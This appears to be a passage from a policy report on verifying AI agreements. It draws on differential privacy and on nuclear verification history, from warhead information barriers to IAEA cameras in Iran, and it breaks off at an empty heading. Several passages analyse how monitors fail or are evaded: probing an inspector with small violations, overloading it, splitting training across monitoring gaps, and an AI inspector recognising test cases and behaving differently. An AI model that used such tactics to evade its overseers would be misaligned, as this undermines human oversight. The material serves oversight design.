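Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what an observer sees. As Microsoft's *Database Privacy* explains it, the system behaves in essentially the same way whether or not any one individual's data is included. Formally, a randomised procedure *M* has this property at level ε if

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

for every pair of databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and every set of outputs *S*. A smaller ε means stronger secrecy.

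Differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever else the observer knows, which matters because outsiders may have other information to combine with a database's answers. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proves that, for this reason, no useful database can guarantee that outsiders will learn nothing new about an individual. Suppose A's spies report that one of B's sites uses exactly twice the national average of computing power. Publishing the average then reveals that site's figure to A, even if the site was left out of the calculation. Differential privacy guarantees only that including the site's data makes little difference to what A can learn.

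Randomised response is the simplest way to achieve differential privacy for a yes/no fact. The inspector gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. Suppose the inspector judges perfectly and A starts out 80% confident that B is complying.

| ε | Probability of a truthful answer | A's confidence after "yes" | A's confidence after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
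| 0.1 | 52% | 82% | 78% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% | 60% |
| 3 | 95% | 99% | 17% |

At a setting of 0.1, the secret is safe but the inspection is almost worthless. At 3, A learns most of what it wanted to know, but B has almost no secrecy left, and the inspector still wrongly flags one compliant party in twenty. With a single facility, every setting involves this conflict because the method hides the same fact that A wants to learn. Repeating the inspection doesn't help either. At 0.1, A could be right 95% of the time by taking the majority of about 1,100 independently randomised answers, but doing so would eliminate B's secrecy.

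Protecting each training run separately, instead of the facility as a whole, would require the verdict to be almost the same with or without any one run. The verifier then could not reliably detect a violation that consists of a single run, as some may.

Differential privacy works much better for totals over many sites. Suppose an international body wants to know how many of 1,000 sites have had a certain kind of safety incident. If each site randomises its own answer at ε = 1, the body can correct for the known error rate and estimate the number with a standard deviation of about 30 sites. If the sites give true answers to a trusted intermediary, which adds random noise only to the total, the standard deviation falls to about 1.4 sites with the same privacy guarantee. This is a good use for an intermediary, though ordinary code can do the adding. The guarantee protects each site's answer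 but not the total, so it suits rival companies better than a state whose main secret is its national computing capacity. A total also can't show which site is breaking the rules.

### Reading a verdict alongside other evidence

A verdict reveals more to a government that already has satellites and spies. Suppose A can see from power lines and cooling equipment that one of B's data centres drew 100 megawatts for forty days, but can't tell whether the centre was training a model or serving customers. Then the inspector attests that B carried out one declared training run there during those days and that it stayed within the rules. The attestation doesn't mention the size of the run, but A can now attribute the power to training. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, A can calculate that the run used about 10²⁶ operations.

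The August 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that this problem will get worse as AI improves. A series of attestations may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of chip outages may show how reliable a country's computing base is. Analysts can combine these with data on power use, satellite images, hiring, publications and supply-chain movements. They can also store the data and study it later with better AI, so B has to consider what each disclosure might reveal in ten years.

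The article's remedy is to separate the compliance signal from the secret, both in the technology and in the institutions that run it. B should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise that they will ignore what they happen to see. But the article acknowledges that filtering leaves A less certain, and that domestic opponents of the agreement can use this uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks. Filtering the inspector's output also doesn't limit what A learns from its own satellites. B would have to judge each proposed verdict by what it adds to everything A might already know, without knowing what A knows.

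### What each safeguard costs

The parties could fix the list of questions in advance, which prevents A from working out a number by asking about one threshold after another, provided that B also checks what the answers would reveal together. But then the inspector couldn't follow up an unexpected clue, and B could put forbidden work where no question would reach it. As a compromise, the parties could agree on 200 questions and draw ten at random on the day, so that B couldn't prepare for the particular ten and A couldn't adapt them. But if only 20 of the 200 would expose a given violation, the inspection would miss it about a third of the time.

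A cap on the number of questions limits the total leakage. Ten verdicts with three possible values can distinguish at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possibilities, if nothing leaks through timing or other channels. But once A has used its last question, B can cheat without fear of another inspection until the quota renews. War on the Rocks describes a similar dispute in 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each one was also a chance to spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests.

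Releasing every verdict at a fixed time closes the timing channel. The main drawback is delay, since easy cases have to wait as long as hard ones. The inspector also has to work to a deadline, so B could submit so much material that the inspector runs out of time and returns an inconclusive verdict. Longer delays also protect secrets that lose their value with age, such as the date of a product launch, but they leave A less time to respond to a violation.

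Pooling the results of several sites into one verdict reveals even less. Separate verdicts on twelve sites could reveal up to 19 bits, compared with 1.6 for a single verdict on all of them. But if that verdict is "no", A doesn't know which site is responsible, and finding it by repeatedly halving the group could take four more questions. Pooling also makes a false alarm more likely. If the inspector wrongly flags a compliant site 5% of the time, independently at each site, it will wrongly flag a fully compliant group of twelve 46% of the time.

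Finally, both sides could receive every verdict. In the business audit that Shumailov and colleagues describe, the regulator and the business both get a notification if the model finds a violation. This lets B keep count of what A has learned, but B also finds out that it has been caught before A has decided how to respond. Worse, B could test the inspector by committing a small violation that it could pass off as a mistake and seeing whether the verdict is still "yes". If B received its copy of each verdict some months after A did, it would learn about the inspector's blind spots more slowly, but until then it couldn't check what the inspector had told A.

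## Nuclear case histories: instruments that measure secrets and show only a result

Since the late 1980s, weapons scientists have been trying to build a device that examines a secret object and reports only whether it passes. Treaties between the United States and Russia limited deployed strategic weapons, which inspectors could count by silo, submarine and bomber. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage or on their way to be dismantled would need such a device to tell whether a sealed container really holds a warhead.

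The nuclear material in a warhead emits gamma rays and neutrons, which a detector can record from outside. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) explains that the radiation pattern depends on which isotopes are present, their amounts and their arrangement. The pattern is therefore good evidence that the object is a warhead, but an inspector who saw all of it could work out the design. Opening the weapon would reveal even more. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* therefore calls absolute confirmation "a fool's errand" and concludes that inspectors must accept some uncertainty.

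### From the detector to the light

An information barrier surrounds an ordinary radiation detector with equipment that lets out only a simple result. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes one such design, called the AVNG, that experts from the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had provisionally agreed on.

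The host (the inspected party) places a closed container in a shielded chamber. One detector records the energies of the gamma rays, which show the proportions of plutonium isotopes. Another counts neutrons and records how they cluster in time, and computers combine the data from both detectors to calculate the mass of plutonium. The computers compare the results with three agreed criteria: that plutonium is present, that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1 (as in weapons-grade material), and that the mass exceeds a threshold. The inspector sees only a yes or a no for each criterion.

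Most of the design is meant to stop anything else from getting out. The computers have no hard drives. Their programs are stored on read-only chips, and the secret data stay in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. The operator can press a few switches but can't type commands. Shielding blocks radio signals in both directions, and the lines to the display carry data only one way. If someone opens a door during a secret measurement, a separate circuit called the security watchdog cuts the power, which erases the data.

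The AVNG also has an open mode, in which the inspector measures unclassified material and sees all the raw data. The watchdog and the measuring equipment share only a power supply, so the detectors and computers cannot detect which mode the device is in. An inspector who has watched it work correctly in open mode therefore has some reason to trust the lights in secure mode.

### The Trilateral Initiative

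The AVNG came out of the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the aim was to let Russia and the United States place plutonium from weapons under IAEA monitoring while it was still in classified form. The agency's usual instruments would have shown its inspectors the material's secret properties. According to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a summary for an IAEA symposium, the three parties held 98 joint events in six years.

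American experts demonstrated a first prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999. A year later they showed another, which measured six attributes instead of three. Both prototypes had intermittent faults in secure mode but not in open mode. Secure mode displayed no diagnostic information, so the engineers spent a long time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, on a one-way line so that the host couldn't use it to tamper with the device.

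Work on the AVNG continued after the Initiative ended in 2002. The United States paid for the final version, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons institute, built it in Sarov. It relied more on software to control access to information than earlier American systems had, and its detectors occupied something like a shielded room instead of shielded boxes (Smith and MacArthur 2019, *AVNG*). *AVNG System Objectives and Concept* (Razinkov et al. 2010) reports that VNIIEF demonstrated it to a joint Russian and American audience in June 2009, with the mass threshold set at 2 kg. This was a technical achievement between former enemies, but the tests used Russian reference materials in a Russian laboratory, so they could show that the device worked and not that it would resist a dishonest host.

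### The UK-Norway Initiative

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, the first to involve a country without nuclear weapons. They reversed roles for the exercises. Norway played a nuclear-armed host with a mock dismantlement plant, and Britain played a non-nuclear inspector. According to the UK government, the two teams negotiated the scope of verification during a visit in December 2008 and held a full inspection of the dismantlement of one notional warhead in June 2009.

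The two countries agreed on a design for an information barrier, and each built one. Hoibraten (2011) describes a portable, battery-powered device made from cheap commercial parts, which shows a green light if fissile material is present and a red light if it is absent. In the exercise it detected cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that stood in for plutonium. A later version measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes, and the partners published its software and circuit diagrams.

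But publishing the design doesn't prove that a particular box matches it. Good equipment also may not be enough to make inspectors confident in an inspection, so the UK-Norway Initiative and King's College London ran six exercises to study what does, with participants from universities in six countries, including Russia and the United States. An American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed that this confidence can be fragile. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that confusion and friction soon developed between the people playing the host and those playing the monitors, although the two governments are close allies.

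### Who keeps the device

Neither project resolved the conflict between what the inspector needs and what the host needs. The inspector needs authentication, or assurance that the device and its result are genuine, while the host needs certification, or assurance that the device does not leak secrets.

If the host builds the device and stores it between visits, the host can be fairly sure it contains no hidden transmitter, but the inspector can't be sure it contains no hidden switch. Alexander Glaser, a physicist at Princeton, told Princeton Engineering (2019) that a host who also owns the weapon and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". If the inspector builds it, the worries are reversed. After the measurement, the inspector wants to take the device apart to look for switches, but the host wants to keep or destroy it in case some component has retained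 secret data.

Random selection can reduce the problem. Suppose the host supplies ten supposedly identical devices, and the inspector picks one for the measurement and takes the other nine home. If the host has rigged one, there is only a one in ten chance that the inspector uses it, and otherwise it ends up in the inspector's laboratory. But the inspector must be able to recognise a hidden switch, which is difficult in a modern chip. The inspector also never gets to examine the device that measured the warhead. Kütt and Glaser conclude that after thirty years of research, no system has satisfied both a host and an inspector.

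### Attributes and templates

The AVNG and the British-Norwegian device check attributes, which are agreed properties such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The parties can negotiate these without showing each other a warhead. But a host who knows the thresholds also knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go undetected, as *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) points out. If a warhead contained 4 kg of plutonium, for example, the host could present 2.1 kg, keep 1.9 kg, and still get three green lights from the AVNG.

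A template check compares the object's whole radiation pattern with that of a reference warhead. It can tell one type of warhead from another and show that no material is missing. It takes only a few minutes with a simple detector, while an attribute check can take hours. But the device has to store the reference pattern, which is secret, and the inspector needs an independent reason to believe that the reference warhead is real. The usual proposal is to take one at random from a deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to put fakes on its own missiles. Without a trusted reference, a template check proves only that the objects are alike, and *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a Sandia National Laboratories review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, notes that they could all be empty containers.

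### Warheads that always give the same count

Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston looked for a way to make the comparison without recording the secret. They presented the idea in 2012 and published it in *Nature* in 2014. In the 2012 version, the host sets two counters to the same random value and the inspector uses one on each object. The counters keep only the remainder after division by eight. If both start at 5 and the measurement adds 4, both end at 1, because 9 leaves a remainder of 1. Each final value looks random by itself, but the two agree if the objects match.

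Glaser, Barak and Goldston then replaced the counters with a detector that has no electronics to tamper with. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* describes tubes of gel filled with tiny liquid droplets. A fast neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble that stays in the gel. The host places the tubes behind the object and fires a beam of neutrons at it. Dense parts of the object stop more neutrons, so the bubble counts form an image of its interior.

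To hide the image, the host puts bubbles into each tube beforehand so that

*N*(preload) + *N*(expected) = *N*(max)

where *N*(max) is a number that both sides know, such as 1,000. Suppose 370 bubbles should form behind one part of a genuine warhead. The host preloads that tube with 630, and the inspector counts about 1,000 afterwards. At a denser point where only 200 should form, the host preloads 800, and the inspector again counts about 1,000. The inspector must never see the preloads, since subtracting them from 1,000 would reveal the image.

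Random variation doesn't reveal the design either. Bubble counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random events, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. If the preload also follows a Poisson distribution, the totals have a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32, whatever is in the container. The inspector could therefore have generated the same list of numbers without measuring anything.

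Suppose the host presents a fake that lets more neutrons through, so that 450 bubbles form at the first point instead of 370. With the honest preload, the total is 630 + 450 = 1,080, which is 2.5 standard deviations too high. The host could bring the total back to 1,000 by preloading 550, but it has to supply tubes in pairs, and the inspector decides at the last moment which tube goes behind the fake and which behind the reference warhead. If the host preloads 550 in the tube meant for the fake and 630 in the tube meant for the reference, and the inspector swaps them, the totals are 1,080 for the fake and 920 for the reference. Over ten such pairs, the chance that the inspector never swaps the tubes is 1 in 1,024.

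In simulations, Glaser and colleagues replaced the tungsten rings in an unclassified test object with lead. They set the alarm threshold so that 5% of genuine objects would fail and need retesting. With 60 to 65 detectors, the best of the statistical tests they tried missed the substitution less than 1% of the time.

Researchers from Princeton University and its plasma physics laboratory built a small version in 2016. They arranged aluminium and steel cubes under a hood, placed seven bubble detectors behind them and combined ten exposures for each arrangement, with a target of 1,191 bubbles per detector. When the cubes matched the reference, the counts deviated from the target by an amount that chance would equal or exceed 47% of the time. Reversing the pattern, adding a steel cube or removing one produced deviations that would occur by chance less than once in a trillion trials. Replacing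 one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect, because a matching object would deviate that much 1.3% of the time. An alarm set to flag 5% of matching objects would have caught this substitution, but one set to flag 1% would have missed it.

The team also calculated a case in which the inspector assigns whole sets of detectors instead of single tubes. Suppose a host presents one genuine reference and nine fakes, with a detector set preloaded to match each, and the inspector distributes the ten sets at random. The reference gets its matching set one time in ten, and the host then escapes detection. If a mismatch goes unnoticed at most 10% of the time, the host's total chance of escaping detection is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. A second independent round lowers it to under 4%.

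The experiment gave good evidence that the physics works, but it used one beam energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material. Princeton University (2016) lists open practical questions, including how to obtain and confirm the reference warhead and whether inspectors could safely fire neutrons at real weapons.

A more basic weakness, according to Marleau and colleagues, is that the secret is safe only when the test succeeds. If the beam failed to switch on, the inspector would see the preloads and therefore the image. If the object sat slightly out of place, its edges would appear in the counts, and even tiny errors could add up to an image over many inspections. The inspector also can't check that the equipment rejects fakes without seeing part of a secret preload. Shuffling the tubes before counting would hide the image, though the spread of the counts might still reveal something. The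 reviewers thought the inspector's last-minute choice was valuable even without bubble detectors, because it reduces the need to trust the equipment.

### Computers too simple to hide anything

Kütt and Glaser kept the information barrier but tried to make its electronics trustworthy. Earlier devices used ordinary personal computer chips, and one ran a version of Windows XP. Their 2019 prototype runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one. Hobbyists have mapped the chip completely and built a large working replica from individual transistors. A chip this limited leaves little room for a hidden program. It's also implausible that its designers planted a flaw to defeat such a device, because nobody had thought of one when they designed the chip in the 1970s.

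The prototype records 262,144 gamma rays in two to three minutes and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. It then compares the count in each group, *M*ᵢ, with the count for the reference object, *T*ᵢ:

χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ

A large total means that the objects differ. In 150 measurements of a cobalt source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added, the totals for the two groups were clearly separate. The whole program takes up about 4,000 bytes, less than two pages of plain text.

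The result shows that a very simple computer can do the calculation, but it doesn't yet show that two hostile states would trust it. The power supply and the circuit that digitises the detector's signal are newer than the processor, so the argument that old hardware is easier to trust doesn't apply to them. The device also stores a secret template, which Kütt and Glaser suggest putting on punched cards. They also suggest comparing the chips with the known design under an X-ray microscope.

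### What carries over to an AI inspector

An AI inspector would create the same dispute over who keeps the machine. If the machine has read B's code, B will not want it to leave the building, and A will want to examine it. A would have one advantage over a nuclear inspector, because it can keep an exact copy of the model and test it at home for as long as it likes. In the 2016 experiment, even detectors from the same batch differed in sensitivity by about 4%. A would still need the attestation hardware to prove that the same model ran in B's facility.

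Choosing test cases at the last minute should also work for AI inspections. A and B could prepare a set of test cases with known violations, and just before the inspection A could choose which ones to mix in with B's real files. If the model failed to flag the planted violations, both sides would know not to trust it before they relied on its verdict about the real files. But the AVNG's safeguard against behaving differently in tests would be hard to reproduce. Its detectors received no signal showing whether a measurement was secret, whereas a language model has to read the files and might work out from their contents which ones are tests.

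Tests would also prove less about an AI model than about a nuclear instrument. Langner and colleagues point out that an inspector can calibrate a barrier only with unclassified material, which may be quite unlike the secret items. For plutonium, scientists can make up for much of this by calculating how the signal changes with mass and shielding. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting how a model will judge B's secret code from how it judged public code. If it misjudged the secret code, the engineers might be unable to find out why, as happened with the faults that appeared only in secure mode.

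An AI intermediary cannot have the simplicity that Kütt and Glaser sought. A model with 100 billion parameters has more than 20 million times as many parameters as the 6502 has transistors. Their argument from age might help a little, because A and B could choose a model released before anyone proposed the treaty, and such a model would be unlikely to contain a backdoor made for the treaty. But B would have had years to look for the model's blind spots, and an old model would probably be worse at understanding new research.

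Zero-knowledge measurement is even harder to transfer to AI agreements. The host can preload 630 bubbles because physics predicts that a genuine warhead will add 370. For a ban on a kind of research, there is no such number to predict, and no reference example that all banned research must resemble. An AI inspector would be most useful for the questions that these nuclear methods cannot handle, so their successes are weak evidence of whether it would work.

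The instruments' failure to enter use is more informative, though it has two possible explanations. Kütt and Glaser blame a lack of trust in electronics. If they are right, the prospects are worse for AI systems, which are far more complicated. But no treaty between the United States and Russia required warhead measurements, so neither government had to decide whether an imperfect device was good enough. That question is still open. A workshop described in VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) addressed how negotiators should balance confidence in verification against its intrusiveness. The Trilateral Initiative spent six years on three yes-or-no questions about plutonium, a material whose physics did not change. By contrast, the computing power used to train frontier AI would grow about 4,000-fold in six years at the rate estimated by the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

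## Nuclear case histories: monitoring without inspectors present

Information barriers for warheads never entered service, but the IAEA has run instruments for decades inside nuclear plants it doesn't control, often with no inspector in the building. They are part of its safeguards, the checks it uses to confirm that states aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. In 2023, the IAEA maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras, verified 26,000 seals and received data remotely from 165 facilities. Its inspectors still spent 14,302 days in the field that year.

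At some plants, inspectors couldn't track the fuel on their own. Canadian CANDU reactors change fuel while running, and inspectors can't reach the fuel until it arrives in the storage pool. Whitlock, in the *Brazilian Journal of Radiation Sciences*, describes how engineers in the late 1970s began building detectors into these reactors to register fuel leaving the core and count the bundles.

### Equipment in someone else's building

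An IAEA camera sits in a sealed case that shows tampering if anyone opens it. The camera adds a time and a digital signature to each picture, so altering a picture invalidates its signature and deleting it leaves a gap in the record. But the signature would still be valid if someone put a photograph of the room in front of the lens, so the IAEA combines cameras with radiation detectors, seals and its own measurements.

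The traditional seal is a wire loop whose ends meet inside a metal cap. An inspector has to remove it and send it to IAEA headquarters in Vienna to find out whether anyone has opened it. Inspectors can check a newer version on the spot. Electronic seals send light through a loop of optical fibre and record the time of any break. For large stores, the IAEA can install a laser curtain that detects anyone entering, so it doesn't have to seal every container.

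The host and the IAEA sometimes share equipment. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), national authorities have supplied cameras for joint use and written software to review the data. Sharing saves money, but the IAEA has to be sure that the host can't change the data before the IAEA receives them. Signing the data at the sensor, before the signal splits between the host and the IAEA, solves part of the problem. But if the host built the sensor, a valid signature proves only that the data came from that sensor, so the IAEA also needs to test the sensor.

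Remote transmission saves inspectors from travelling to collect data and lets the IAEA notice failing equipment early. The agency reports that its digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended sensors worked more than 99.9% of the time they were used in the year to June 2025, which it attributes to duplicate components and preventive maintenance. The equipment also helped it keep track of nuclear material in Ukraine, where inspectors had difficulty reaching some sites. The agency's roughly 55,600 registered items of equipment, which also include computers and laboratory instruments, cost over €259 million.

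### Quantities and deadlines

Safeguards aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity of nuclear material within a set time. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. The deadline depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. The standard deadlines are one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for such material in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched or natural uranium.

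Suppose a store holds 100 containers, each with 2 kg of plutonium. Removing a significant quantity means emptying four of them. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one empty container, inspectors have to open 44 at random, and a one-month deadline means doing this every month. But if seals and cameras show that nobody has touched the containers since the last visit, the inspectors might accept a 20% chance of finding an empty one, which requires opening only six.

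This unbroken record, called continuity of knowledge, lets inspectors rely on earlier measurements instead of repeating them. If a camera fails for a week and no other instrument covers the gap, they may have to go back to opening 44 containers.

The IAEA now also plans its inspections around each state's possible routes to weapons material. Its analysts estimate whether each route would take two years or less, two to five years, or longer. They assign more frequent and intensive checks to short routes and to those involving sensitive material. By June 2025, the IAEA had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states. For almost all of them, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell.

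For AI, the nearest equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium is the number of operations needed to train a forbidden model. Suppose it is 10²⁵, and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second. The time B needs then depends on how many chips it can divert:

| Chips diverted | Time to perform 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days |

If B secretly uses a tenth of a 100,000-chip cluster, it finishes its run in 29 days. If A needs two weeks to respond, monitoring has to detect the run within about 15 days. If B uses the whole cluster, it finishes before A can respond, even if A finds out immediately. A detection deadline for AI would therefore have to depend on the size of the cluster, and for the largest clusters A might need a way to stop a run as well as detect it.

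AI is also harder to monitor than nuclear material in two ways. First, researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computation, so monitors have to detect smaller and smaller amounts of it. If the requirement halved every year, a training run that now takes 10,000 chips a month would take them less than four days in three years. Second, copying model weights leaves the original in place, so there is no shortage for inspectors to measure, as there is when a state steals plutonium. A deadline for detecting theft is of little use for weights that already exist, because a thief can copy them in hours and nobody can be sure of recovering every copy.

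### Iran's cameras

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA could monitor the workshops where Iran made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Ordinary safeguards don't routinely cover these workshops, since they contain no nuclear material. But a state can build uncounted centrifuges there and install them in a secret plant.

Iran stopped applying the nuclear deal's extra monitoring measures in February 2021, almost three years after the United States left the deal. Under a temporary arrangement, the cameras continued recording, but Iran held the recordings and would hand them over only if the deal was restored. In June that year, saboteurs attacked a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, and Iran removed the cameras there. Iranian officials suggested that the attackers might have used the cameras to spy on the site. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, rejected this and showed one of the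 cameras to journalists in Vienna. The Jerusalem Post reported that Iran then agreed to let the agency install replacements.

In June 2022, the IAEA's board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras and other equipment installed under the deal, but left in place about 40 cameras that were part of ordinary safeguards. Grossi warned that within three or four weeks the agency would no longer be able to piece together what had happened since the removal. Work to put cameras back at several sites began in 2023, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran*, but new cameras couldn't show how many centrifuges Iran had made while the old ones were gone.

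In June 2026, the IAEA still could not give its board any information about Iran's stock of centrifuges (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, 2026). It dated the problem to February 2021, when it lost access to the workshops. Cameras kept running until June 2022, but they were of no use to the IAEA because it never saw the recordings.

The removal of the cameras explains only part of what the IAEA has lost. Inspectors could still measure Iran's declared uranium until June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked its nuclear facilities. The agency withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. A new inspection agreement reached in September lasted only until November. When the IAEA asked again for access in early 2026, Iran replied that normal safeguards would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations".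 Iran has some reason to worry, since the inspected sites were among those bombed, but the attacks don't prove that inspections helped the attackers plan them.

The IAEA estimates that just before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The standard deadline for checking such material is one month, but by June 2026 the agency had been unable to check it for almost a year. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels near Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying, and Iran didn't let inspectors in. In the three months before the report, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

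A tamper-evident camera can show that someone has interfered with it, but it can't stop the host country from removing it. The removal did at least warn other governments immediately. But Britain, France, Germany and the United States were still introducing a resolution on Iran's compliance at the IAEA board's June 2026 meeting, a year after the board had found Iran in breach of its obligations (UK Government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026).

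### The gate at Votkinsk

The American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory had a narrower task. The INF Treaty banned the SS-20, which the factory had assembled, but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile it still made. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from outside, and both missiles left the factory in closed canisters. The United States therefore needed to know what was in each canister, but the Soviet Union didn't want Americans inside the factory.

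The solution was to monitor the exits, where inspectors could stop and measure any vehicle large enough to hold an SS-20. They could also open a small number of canisters each year, and they installed an X-ray machine to examine part of each canister. This let the Soviet Union keep its production methods secret while the United States checked the one product it cared about. By 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty. There is no public evidence that an SS-20 left Votkinsk while the inspectors were there.

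Even here, the equipment worked only because the host cooperated. In March 1990, the two sides disagreed about how to use the X-ray machine, and Soviet officials shipped several missiles without a scan. The inspectors could protest but could not stop the shipments. The governments then agreed on procedures, probably because both still wanted the treaty. The Soviet Union also had inspectors at the factory in Utah and risked losing that access if monitoring broke down.

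Monitoring one factory's gate also reveals nothing about other factories. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019. A different organisation, based in Yekaterinburg, developed the missile, so inspectors at Votkinsk would probably have missed it even if their mission had continued past 2001.

An AI agreement could use a similar approach by monitoring the network cables that leave a data centre. But a model is much easier to smuggle out than a missile. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a memory card. A data centre would therefore need searches of people and equipment at the door as well as monitors on its cables. B could also use a forbidden model inside the building without ever taking it out.

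### Software that reviews the pictures

If each of the IAEA's 1,376 cameras took a picture every ten minutes, they would produce almost 200,000 pictures a day. Most would show an empty hall or routine work. The IAEA has authorised deep-learning software to help review such images at seven facilities in Canada and has validated it for one in Japan. The agency says the software has substantially reduced the time inspectors spend on reviews, but it gives no rates for misses or false alarms, so outsiders can't judge whether the software is as reliable as a person.

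Even if the software wrongly flagged only one harmless picture in 10,000, it would produce about 20 false alarms a day. An inspector can handle these by looking at the pictures and dismissing them. If an AI inspector releases only a verdict, a human who checked its alarms this way would see the secrets it was supposed to protect. The two sides would have to tolerate more errors, or let a second AI system or a few people confined to the site review each alarm.

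The tasks also differ in difficulty. Software that reviews images from a fuel store looks for a known kind of object, such as a transport cask, in a familiar room. An AI inspector would have to recognise banned research that someone had disguised. The IAEA runs a language model on its own computers, but only as an internal chatbot for administrative work. The agency's experience with image review is therefore good evidence that states will accept AI as an aid to inspectors, but not that they would accept an AI's judgement in place of an inspector's.

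### Arms control after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year, but these stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. A successor that depended on inspections would have to overcome the distrust that kept them from resuming.

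Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists have proposed "inspections without inspectors". Each side would monitor the other with satellites and other remote sensors, use AI to help sort the images, and cooperate to make the other side's images more useful. For example, a state might open the hatch of a missile silo at an agreed time so that a satellite could photograph it. The 1991 START treaty set a precedent by letting each side ask the other to display some of its mobile missiles and bombers for satellites.

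Satellite monitoring avoids placing foreign inspectors on military bases, but it still depends partly on the host's consent, because a satellite can't see inside a silo unless the host opens the hatch. Satellites also can't count the warheads under a missile's nose cone, which New START inspectors could do on site. They would be even less useful for AI agreements, since they can't show what a data centre's chips are computing.

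### Running an AI inspector for years

An AI inspector in a data centre would need people to visit it to check that the chips matched the agreed inventory, look for cables that weren't on the plans and replace broken parts. These people wouldn't have to read B's code, so B might accept technicians from a neutral country. But the right to visit would have to survive a political crisis, because A would need the visits most when B was most tempted to stop them.

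The parties would also have to plan for faults. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 monitoring devices, each of which works without a gap in 99.9% of inspection periods. If they fail independently, all of them work in only about 37% of periods (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), so an agreement that treated every gap as a violation would find an honest host guilty in the other 63%. With two devices at every point, the chance that both fail at one or more points is only about 0.1% per period, but a power cut could still disable both. The technicians would need spare devices that both sides had already approved, and a rule about who keeps the broken ones, since these may contain B's secrets.

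Some gaps would happen anyway, so the agreement would have to specify how much missing time to allow. After a gap in the record of a plutonium store, inspectors can measure the plutonium again. A gap in the record of a data centre is more like the one at Iran's centrifuge workshops, because counting the chips afterwards doesn't show what they produced. At the rate assumed earlier, a cluster of 100,000 chips can perform 10²⁵ operations in about 69 hours. The agreement would have to limit the total missing time, because if it only limited each gap to three hours, B could save its progress and finish the run over 24 gaps.

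A strict rule would stop the chips whenever monitoring stops. B would then gain nothing by sabotaging a monitor, but every fault would interrupt its commercial services, and A would have a reason to cause faults. A milder rule would let the chips continue but require B to account for the missing hours, for instance by letting the inspector repeat part of the computation from saved files. If B couldn't account for them, the verdict would be inconclusive, and the technicians would have to visit before the missing hours added up to enough time for a forbidden run.

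## Engineering prototypes: proving which inspector ran

When A receives a "yes" from a machine inside B's data centre, it needs evidence that the agreed inspector produced the answer, because B could have installed a program that approves everything. B also needs evidence that the agreed inspector is running before it hands over its files, since a different program might copy them. Engineers have built prototypes that supply this evidence with little overhead, but these rely on a chip maker that both sides trust, and rival states may not have one.

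### What the parties agree on

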